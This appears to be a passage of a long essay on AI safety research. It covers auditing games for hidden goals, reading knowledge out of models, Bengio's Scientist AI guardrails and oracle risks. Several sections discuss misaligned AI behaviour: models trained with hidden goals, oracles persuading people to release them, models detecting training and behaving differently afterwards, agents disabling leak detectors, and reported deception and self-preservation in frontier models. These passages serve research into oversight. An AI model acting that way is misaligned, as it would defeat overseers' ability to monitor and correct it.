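Olah proposed measuring progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly modifies a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to find the change using only interpretability tools. Researchers have since played a version with language models, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and another tries to discover it. Repeated success would be good evidence that the tools can detect the kinds of goal people know how to plant. An optimiser that arose by itself during training might look quite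 different, and nobody could tell the auditors if they had missed it.

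## What knowledge has been read out of models so far?

Researchers have looked for new knowledge inside models of chess, disease, planets, proteins and genomes, but no published case yet fully shows that microscope AI works. Such a case would need a previously unknown finding that came from a model's internals, not only its answers, and that other researchers then confirmed. The closest results are a set of chess concepts from AlphaZero and a possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease.

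### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. A 2022 study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many familiar chess concepts in its network, although the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have.

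AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and some weaker ones. The team assumed that AlphaZero often prefers a line because it contains more of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. They therefore looked for a vector v, a list with one number per neuron, that satisfies

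v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred line, z⁻ is its activity in a weaker line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer has three neurons. At one step, their activity is (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 5, 3) in the weaker one. At the next step, it is (3, 4, 2) in the preferred line and (1, 6, 0) in the weaker one. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1, so it passes. The vector (0, 0, 1) gives 1 against 3 at the first step, so it fails. More complicated vectors such as (3, 1, 0) also pass, but the method favours vectors with mostly zero entries, because a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. Finding such a vector is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve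 reliably even for a layer with thousands of neurons.

Many of the resulting vectors represented known ideas or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them. To test whether each concept could be taught, they collected positions that illustrated it and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them. They kept the concept only if this student initially chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the examples, then improved on examples it had not seen. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To find new concepts, the team tried to rebuild each vector from the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games and, separately, from its activity during grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

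The novelty filter shows that a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it doesn't show that no human knows the idea. The grandmasters' comments are some further evidence of novelty, since they described certain moves as "something new" and "not natural". In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could give up the queen several moves later and still come out ahead. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice is very unusual.

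### What four grandmasters learned

The team tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in the middle stage. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

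| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The percentages come from the 2023 version by Schut and colleagues. The 2025 paper gives the last result as 7 of 15, but the 6-percentage-point gain it reports fits 7 of 16. The players' combined score rose from 25% to 46%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and stayed the same on three. If gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time.

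The study had no comparison group of players, such as one that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions instead of positions grouped by concept, so the players may have improved only because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. They did make this comparison with the student networks, and those trained on a concept's examples improved much more than those trained on random positions.

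A comparison group shown random positions would also have revealed how much the internals contributed. The grandmasters saw positions and AlphaZero's moves, which are outputs, but no concept vectors or descriptions of the concepts. The researchers used the internals only to choose and group the positions. If random positions had taught the players just as much, there would have been little reason to look inside the network.

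AlphaZero is also the wrong kind of model for microscope AI. It was trained to win and it searches for good moves, so it would break Hubinger's rule against optimisation. The method of finding concepts depends on that search, because it compares the sequence of moves the search selects with sequences it discards. A model that only predicts what happens next may have no discarded plans to compare.

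Still, the study suggests a way to teach a concept that has no name, which is one of the harder problems for microscope AI. The researchers could not say exactly what some of the concepts were, but good examples may have been enough to teach them. Schut and colleagues rightly call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept. Nobody seems to have repeated it with other players.

### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

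The Alzheimer's case is closer to the original idea, because the model learned by prediction and the finding is about the natural world. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes work with Prima Mente, which develops AI for diagnosing brain diseases.

Dying cells release DNA fragments into the blood. These fragments carry methylation, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, to predict sequences of DNA letters and tags. Its researchers then used the model's internal activity to train a classifier that recognises Alzheimer's. Their data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

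Goodfire's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity in the last layer of Pleiades into features, then calculated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This surprised the team, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

The researchers tested the idea by building a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths and could run without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 possible clues. With so many clues and only 81 people, some would match the diagnoses by chance, so the researchers repeatedly resampled the data and kept the 11 clues that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 samples. Then they tried the classifier on 25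 people from a different study.

The classifier's performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. If the test group had 10 patients and 15 healthy people, there would be 150 patient-healthy pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier scored the patient higher in 117 of them.

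| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length is probably informative, since its interval lies above 0.5. But the lower end is close to chance, and the interval overlaps with the one for methylation from 0.56 to 0.79. Twenty-five people are too few to show that length is the better marker. The final classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests it doesn't simply detect any brain disease.

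The team used the model's internals to decide where to look and to help set the length ranges that some of the measures use. Those ranges also fit what biologists knew about how cells package DNA. The team then picked the 11 clues with an ordinary statistical procedure, and the classifier does not use the nine features themselves. Cancer researchers had used fragment length as a marker for years, so someone could have tried it for Alzheimer's without examining a model's internals. Goodfire's researchers describe the benefit modestly, as a way to choose which hypotheses to test first.

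It is also unclear how much of Pleiades' knowledge the simple classifier captures. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, but that figure isn't comparable with the classifier's AUROC for Alzheimer's alone.

Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built* calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). It may be the first, but calling it "major" is premature. The company sells interpretability tools and is reporting its own work. The 25 people came from an independent study, but the team that built the classifier also tested it. Goodfire said in January that tests on larger groups were under way, and no results seem to have appeared by December 2026. Even if larger tests confirm the marker,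 biologists will still have to find out whether the disease changes how DNA breaks apart or whether fragment length is only correlated with some other factor.

### A model that predicts orbits without a law of gravity

Both cases assume that a model that predicts or plays well has learned something worth reading. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by checking whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits had learned Newton's law of gravity. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits accurately as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that also applies to tides and falling objects.

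Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The model predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. To find out what it had learned, the researchers developed an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data.

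In one of their simpler tests of the probe, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay put. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on a small number of labelled sequences. If the model has learned to keep track of position, it should give these two sequences the same label, even if that label is wrong. Across many random labellings, it should also tend to give different labels to sequences that end in different places. The probe checks both, because a model that always answered 1 would pass the first check.

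In this test, the transformer's preferred next step was always legal. But it scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that end in the same place alike, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78. In another test, models trained to draw the board in the game Othello from a list of moves often drew a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right next moves. This suggests the models had kept enough information to predict the next move but lost some of the rest.

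For the planets, the researchers trained the model further on examples of the gravitational force, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its answers. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When the researchers instead trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time, so the program was not the problem.

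Even perfect interpretability tools might therefore have found no law of gravity in this network, because it apparently hadn't learned one. But the probe tests how a model learns new tasks and doesn't examine its internals, so it could miss a law that the model contains but doesn't use.

### Changing the training so that there is a law to find

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the orbit model's internals and traced much of the failure to the way positions were fed in. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random vector. At the start of training, the vectors for two neighbouring intervals were therefore as unrelated as those for two intervals at opposite ends of the solar system. Training only partly fixed this. The network still represented a circular orbit internally as a fuzzy cloud of points,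 which is a poor basis for calculating distances.

Liu and colleagues gave the network the actual coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With these changes and a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse to the past orbit and continued it, as Kepler might have done. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it calculated forces. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt,

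next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

A network given only the last two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the acceleration, which gravity determines.

This makes the original result less discouraging, since small changes to the training produced a law that people could find. The changes reflect general assumptions, such as that nearby places are similar, and none was specific to gravity. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted, so they could tell when they had it. Someone studying an unknown disease would not know how much history to give the network, and would have to train several versions and compare what they learned. The version that fitted ellipses also contained real knowledge, since an astronomer who read an ellipse out of a network in 1600 would have made a great discovery.

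In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) go further, arguing that interpretability is about "interpreting the model, not the world" and that developers have to encourage a model to organise its knowledge into reusable mechanisms as it learns. Besides the orbits, they cite models of single cells such as Geneformer and scGPT. Researchers found that these models' internal connections reflected which genes are active together, not which genes control others.

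If gene A switches on both B and C, then B and C will rise and fall together. A model may therefore connect them, even though a drug that blocks B will have no effect on C. The cell models also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene.

Posner and colleagues are right that reading a model can't recover a mechanism it never learned. But microscope AI doesn't always need the mechanism, because a correlation nobody had noticed can still be valuable if a trial then tests it, as in the hospital example.

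### Protein models and their unlabelled features

Researchers have tried to read knowledge out of models most often in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden parts of the chain, much as other language models predict words. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as studying the model to learn about the biology.

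So far, researchers have mostly found biology they already knew. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) identified up to 2,548 features per layer in the protein model ESM-2 and matched them with up to 143 known concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. Some features also pointed to entries missing from protein databases, which is useful but closer to proofreading than to discovery. Researchers at MIT found that features in protein models mainly represented protein families and certain functions. In MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, one of them, Onkar Gujral, said that people might learn new biology this way "at some point", once the models are much more powerful.

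These matches do show that the method can recover real biology from a model that learned only from sequences. But any new biology would probably be among the features that match nothing known. *RumiFold* (2026) compared the features of a protein-folding model with thousands of known concepts across 100,000 proteins. It could label 13.7% of the features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained set. Most of the labeled features detect a particular protein family or part of one. The other 86% might include new biology, but they might also be mixtures of known concepts or autoencoder errors.

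It is easy to make that figure look better. ESMC, a model released in 2026 by the research organisation Biohub, also has a set of 16,384 features, and according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), AI agents wrote a biological description for every one. But an agent that has to describe a feature will always produce something, so a full set of descriptions is not evidence that every feature is understood. The paper reports 1,431 features for disordered regions, the parts of a protein without a fixed shape, while Latent Space's *ESM* gives about 686. The counting methods may have differed, but a twofold gap suggests that the categories are loose. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which each label has to imply a prediction that could turn out to be false, though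 even there scientific discovery is still a hope for the future.

The most promising new case of 2026 is the ESM Atlas, in which Biohub organises 6.8 billion proteins by the features the model ESMC has learned. Biologists usually look for related proteins by comparing sequences, which can miss proteins that do similar jobs but have little sequence in common, and the atlas can find some of these. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) gives the example of Fanzor and TnpB, two kinds of protein that cut DNA and could be useful for gene editing. The atlas groups them together despite their very different sequences. Biologists already knew of this connection, so it is a good test of the atlas but not a discovery.

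Biohub also offers the atlas, which contains billions of proteins, as a way to generate hypotheses about the many that nobody has characterised. It would be a clear success if researchers used the atlas to predict an untested role for one of these proteins and another laboratory then confirmed it.

### Genome models

Genome models have given similar results. Goodfire and the Arc Institute split the activity of Evo 2, a large model of DNA, into features and published the work in *Nature*. They found that the model's internal activity arranges species in a pattern that matches the tree of life. The model had not been given this tree, which biologists have been drawing since the nineteenth century.

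Goodfire also worked with the Mayo Clinic to predict which genetic variants cause disease. It reports the best performance so far on 839,000 variants from ClinVar, a public database, and has published predictions for all 4.2 million variants ClinVar contains, along with the features behind each prediction. Doctors could find this very useful, particularly for variants whose effects are unknown. But the main product is a list of predictions, so the work is closer to an oracle with explanations than to a microscope. The explanations would themselves be findings if they revealed a general reason why certain variants are harmful and experiments confirmed it.

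### General language models

Nothing comparable exists for general language models such as Claude or GPT. Researchers have learned a great deal about how these models work, but not about the subjects covered in their training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that people can describe many neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. One neuron, for example, mostly relates to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. This tells us about the model, but nothing about Colorado or tornadoes. The same is true of the features that lead from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

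Part of the reason is that researchers understand so little of these models. In the debate over Cammarata's essay, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). It isn't clear how to measure such a percentage, and Cammarata is much more optimistic. But researchers looking for new knowledge in a large model would mostly be searching parts that no one understands yet.

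The training data also make new knowledge harder to find in language models. Pleiades learned from measurements that no person could read through, so it could easily contain a pattern that nobody had noticed. A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, so somebody already knew most of its facts. Anything new would have to be a connection between facts from different places, such as a chemical reaction described in one field that solves a problem in another. Researchers who found such a connection inside a model would still have to check that nobody had published it, and they could probably have found it more easily by asking the model a question.

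## Could a model that only answers questions do the same job?

An oracle is a compromise between the two proposals. Like a microscope AI, it takes no actions, but people ask it questions instead of reading its internals. If they could trust the answers, they would need neither a hand-written world model nor tools for reading a neural network. The most developed oracle proposal is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero. It would answer questions with probabilities, and people could use it to check the actions that agents propose.

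### Scientist AI and its guardrail

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide Scientist AI into two components. One generates theories that could explain the data, in the form of statements about causes and effects. The other, the inference machine, is a neural network that answers questions by averaging over what the theories predict. A theory counts for more if it is short and if it fits the data:

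weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data under that theory

Scientist AI is meant to avoid overconfidence. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but only one predicts that a new drug damages the liver. Ordinary training might happen to produce a model that relies on the other theory and estimates almost no risk. Scientist AI would keep both theories and estimate a substantial risk.

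The theories can be much simpler than the network that uses them. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. Bengio and colleagues hope that compact theories of the world could likewise generate unlimited practice examples for the inference machine. They acknowledge that the methods they would use to generate theories have so far worked only for short theories in particular fields. They also expect many of the inference machine's answers to be hard to interpret fully, though a user could ask for more and more detailed explanations.

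"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, has the first two but can hardly act. Scientist AI, the system the paper proposes, would be intelligent but have no goals. Its only output would be a probability, and it would keep no memory from one question to the next.

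A model that only answers questions could act as a guardrail. Given a safety rule, which people could write in ordinary language, it would identify the plausible interpretations and estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of them. A program would block the action if the estimate was above a threshold. For example, if the rule was to protect customers' data and an agent proposed deleting some old backups, the guardrail would have to account for "protect" meaning either keeping the data secret or keeping it available. Unlike the gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI, this guardrail doesn't need a formal definition of harm, but it relies on an estimate instead of requiring a proof.

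### A bound on harm

In some cases, a risk estimate can come with a guarantee. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the risk estimates from all the theories may give a figure that is too low, because the wrong theories can outweigh the right one. Using the highest estimate never understates the risk, but there is usually some far-fetched theory on which the action is a disaster.

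The solution is to use the highest estimate among the plausible theories. To decide which are plausible, the guardrail ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Then

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every moment, however long the system runs, provided that

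α < δ × (starting weight of the true theory)

The proof uses the same idea as the water tank's certificate. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by that theory's weight never rises. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. Unless that happens, the guardrail keeps the true theory, so the highest risk estimate is at least the true risk.

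This result doesn't assume that observations are independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. When observations are independent, a simpler rule is to find the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, and use that theory's probability of harm. This rule is reliable once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't establish how much is enough.

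### Two theories about a reactor

Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant is about to raise a reactor's temperature, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of causing a leak. Two theories start with equal weight. One is that the reactor is stable, in which case the higher temperature has a 1% chance of causing a leak. The other is that it is unstable, in which case the chance is 50%.

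Engineers can do small test runs to learn whether the reactor is stable. A test goes smoothly with probability 0.9 if the reactor is stable and 0.6 if it is unstable, so each smooth test multiplies the odds of stability by 1.5. For the bound to hold with 99% probability, α must be below 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The engineers choose 0.004.

| Smooth tests in a row | Weight of the "unstable" theory | Average risk of a leak | Cautious bound |
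|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.5% | 50% |
| 6 | 8.1% | 4.95% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 14 | 0.34% | 1.2% | 1% |

A guardrail that used the average would allow the higher temperature after six smooth tests. The cautious guardrail would allow it only after fourteen, when the weight of the "unstable" theory falls below 0.4%.

If the reactor is unstable and the engineers keep testing, the average will at some point allow the higher temperature in about 8% of cases, compared with about 0.3% for the cautious bound. If the reactor is stable, the higher temperature is acceptable and caution only delays the change. Some tests go badly even in a stable reactor, so the average would take about 11 tests to allow the change and the cautious bound about 25.

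The guarantee requires the true theory to be one of those under consideration. If the reactor is stable only while its catalyst is fresh, and neither theory includes the catalyst, the bound could be badly wrong. Choosing α also requires knowing roughly how much weight the true theory started with. That is easy with two theories, but a realistic system would have an enormous number. If the true theory took 100 bits to write down, its starting weight might be about 2^(−100), and α would have to be below 10^(−32). Even if the evidence had already eliminated every theory but these two, discarding the "unstable" one would take 183 smooth tests in a row instead of 14.

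In practice, a neural network would also have to estimate the weights, and the theorem doesn't cover its errors. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, along with the possibility that an agent learns to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

Researchers tested several guardrails in a simple game. A player repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and any reward that is too large causes an explosion that ends the game. The player starts with 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards and learns from each result. With a low α, the cautious guardrail prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the player earned little. With a high α, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the cautious guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer it in practice.

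Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed when it allowed a 10% risk on each turn, because 25 turns at that risk carry a 93% chance of an explosion. A useful guardrail therefore has to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action.

The cautious rule has a clearer advantage when an agent might tamper with a sensor. While the reactor's leak detector works, the theories "harm means a leak" and "harm means that the detector reports a leak" fit the data equally well. A guardrail that relied on the second theory might let the agent disable the detector. The cautious guardrail keeps both theories, so it can block the agent's first attempt to disable the detector if tampering also counts as harm under the first theory.

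### What LawZero has done

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that frontier models were developing dangerous behaviour such as deception and self-preservation. Particle News' *Yoshua Bengio Launches LawZero to Build Non-Agentic Scientist AI* reports initial funding of nearly $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, gives a figure of $40 million. LawZero also announced a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025.

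Under the 2025 plan, researchers would adapt an existing language model to serve as a guardrail in the short term. In the long term, they would train Scientist AI from scratch so that it would not inherit human drives from a model trained to imitate people. Particle News reported that LawZero would spend 18 to 24 months validating the idea on open-source models, a period that ends between December 2026 and June 2027.

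LawZero's main publication so far is its July 2026 safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The safety case sets out requirements for preparing the training data but no finished algorithm for doing so. LawZero seems to have published no results from a working Scientist AI by early December 2026, so the case for Scientist AI is still almost entirely theoretical.

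### Answers that change what they predict

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the risk is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the risk becomes 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so a system trained only for accuracy could give either one.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In this example, the answer might be 5%, and the oracle would not be selecting between futures. However, that answer assumes the forecast stays secret, so it could be wrong once people read it. The question's premise can also contradict the system's data. If the data implied that every forecast gets published, "nobody sees this one" would have probability zero. Any probability conditional on it would be undefined, so nothing would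 constrain the system's answer. The 2025 plan would therefore reject questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises.

In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues let the system predict the effect of publishing each possible forecast. Separate code then chooses among the forecasts that would be accurate once published. It might choose a forecast of 5% because fewer people would lose their savings. This choice still steers events, but people can read the reason for it in the code and dispute it.

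A prediction can also fulfil itself without anyone intending it. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), a paper on medical prediction models, cites work on accurate models that produce harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if a model predicts that certain patients will die even with surgery, doctors may stop operating on them. The patients then die, and the model looks accurate. Asking separately what would happen with and without surgery helps only if the data or the theories can distinguish the two.

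An oracle with a goal of its own could choose answers that persuade people to release it. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke assume that the oracle wants to escape and that at least one possible answer would get it out. One of their remedies is to let it choose only from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. This suits a guardrail much better than a scientific adviser, because a guardrail only has to answer "allow" or "block", while an adviser writes long explanations. The short list prevents persuasion, but a false "allow" would still let a dangerous action through.

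### Turning an oracle back into an agent

A short program can turn an oracle into an agent. The program lists 20 possible actions, queries the oracle for the probability that each will achieve a goal, and carries out the best one. It then adds the result to the next set of questions and repeats. This can work even if every answer is honest and the oracle retains nothing between questions, because the program stores the goal and the earlier results.

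The 2025 paper acknowledges that people might do this by accident as well as on purpose. It proposes using a second copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous questions and answers, but someone who controls the computer could remove that copy. The paper says technical measures alone aren't enough and also calls for laws and treaties.

LawZero is itself researching agentic extensions. In its design, any goal-seeking would happen in separate code that people can audit, and the guardrail would check each step. This would make the goals easier to inspect than those of an ordinary agent. But the 2026 safety case covers only the predictor, so the agent built around it would need its own safety case.

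Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail for someone else's agent must be at least as capable as that agent, or the agent may find harmful plans that the guardrail doesn't recognise. People would therefore need a highly capable oracle they could trust before they used the agent. The guardrail works by withholding approval, which is safe only when doing nothing is safe, so it may need a backup like the gatekeeper's.

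### Learning from text full of human goals

A model trained to continue human text learns to predict lies, threats and sales talk as well as facts. Scientist AI's training data would therefore distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". Suppose 1,000 websites claim that a herb cures colds. The system would treat each claim as an event and look for its cause. The herb might work, or a company might have paid people to praise it. A clinical trial would help decide between these explanations. Users would ask the system whether the herb works, not what a website would say about it.

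This assumes that facts usually explain what people write better than other causes do. Bengio and colleagues present this as a premise that researchers should test, for example by checking whether the system answers consistently when a question is translated or rephrased. The assumption is most doubtful where nearly everyone repeats the same mistake and nobody has taken a measurement that would reveal it.

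In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) try to get useful predictions from an ordinary language model. They compare its training data to the view from a set of cameras, because the model learns to predict what gets recorded. A user who wants help with a research problem could describe a good team starting work on it, then ask the model to predict the team's report a year later. To do this well, the model would have to predict what the team would discover.

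The user can specify only what a camera or document would show, which may not be true. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals a diamond from a vault after putting a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. A model that correctly predicts the camera's view will show the diamond even though it is gone. Similarly, a document headed "a correct proof by a careful mathematician" may be wrong and written by someone careless, because anyone can write that heading.

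Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned that the model may predict text written by another AI. If a user asks for a report far beyond what people can do, the model may predict it as the work of an advanced AI. If the model also rates that AI as probably malign, an accurate prediction will contain whatever a malign AI would write. The user can try to describe a situation in which people are the likely authors, but this becomes harder as AI systems write more of the world's text. Describing such a situation also limits what the method can deliver, and Hubinger and colleagues recommend the method only for abilities at or slightly above human level.

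Hubinger's STEM AI proposal goes further by excluding information about people from the training data as far as possible. A model trained on chemistry without any information about people would have no human drives to imitate and would not learn how to persuade its users. However, scientific papers also contain examples of human argument, ambition and sometimes fraud, so developers might have to limit the data to measurements, equations and formal proofs. A model trained only on those might not be able to interpret questions in ordinary language. It could perhaps estimate whether a reactor will leak, but not whether an email will trick its reader into revealing a password, so it couldn't act as a general guardrail.

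### Showing that the answers are honest

People can check some answers, such as proofs, without trusting the oracle that gave them. They can also check forecasts by testing whether events the oracle rates as 10% likely happen about one time in ten. But catastrophes are too rare to test forecasts of them this way, and the oracle might give honest forecasts only for the events that people check.

A study by Fornasiere and colleagues, listed among LawZero's own research, adds to this worry. It examines whether language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity with random noise or with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Dropout is also used in training, so the study discusses whether a model could use it to detect that it is being trained. Such a model could behave well in training and differently afterwards.

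The 2026 safety case therefore relies on its argument about coordinated errors, which its main theorem turns into a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of error before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion. But nobody can currently compute either number. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

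The theorem also does not cover harm from honest mistakes, yet a guardrail could mistakenly approve a single action that kills thousands of people.

Bengio and colleagues also argue in their 2025 paper that the preference for short theories works against hidden goals, since describing a goal takes extra bits. This is a reasonable argument against a goal that has to be added to a theory, but it doesn't address the malign-predictor argument, which doesn't require adding one.

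A remaining difficulty is that a model's answers may not match what it has learned internally. Scientist AI would have to explain its predictions in sentences and give each sentence a probability. Training would penalise explanations that were inconsistent or didn't help to predict the data. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

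Bengio and colleagues are more cautious in their safety case, conceding that some of what the model knows might not be expressible in sentences, and that a learned optimiser could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They rely on their theorem to make this unlikely. Researchers could get separate evidence from interpretability by looking inside the model for signs that it was distinguishing training from real use, or estimating a risk it didn't report.

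## Can either approach compete with agents?

A safe system does little good if everyone uses a dangerous one instead. Provably safe AI has better prospects of competing with agents, because engineers can add a proof checker to an agent, whereas microscope AI requires people to do without agents.

### Two tests of competitiveness

Hubinger calls a method training competitive if a team can use it without losing its lead over its rivals. If the team is six months ahead, a method that adds two months to development passes, but one that adds a year fails. A method is performance competitive if the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger requires both because a team could be safe by building nothing, but that wouldn't prevent anyone else from causing a catastrophe.

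The first step of microscope AI, training a predictor, is competitive with training an agent. Developers already build language models this way, and Hubinger expected in 2020, when GPT-2 was a leading example, that powerful predictors would be competitive to train. The effort needed to interpret them was uncertain then and still is, since nobody has thoroughly interpreted a large model.

Hubinger calls performance perhaps the biggest question mark for microscope AI. It can't steer a robot's hand, and it doesn't help with decisions that are too numerous to pay people to make. A bank that had people screen a million card payments a day, at one minute each, would need about 2,100 of them working eight-hour shifts. It could instead study a model once, find a general rule for spotting fraud and have a simple program apply it. But criminals would change their methods, and the bank would have to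 study a model again each time.

The tests in Hubinger's paper also apply to provably safe AI, which the paper doesn't cover. A gatekeeper checks an AI system's actions without changing how developers train it, so they needn't lose much of their lead by using one. Most of the human work goes into the world model and the safety specification, which people produce once for each setting rather than for each decision. If a team spends 1,000 hours describing a warehouse and the gatekeeper then checks a million robot movements, that is 3.6 seconds of human work per movement.

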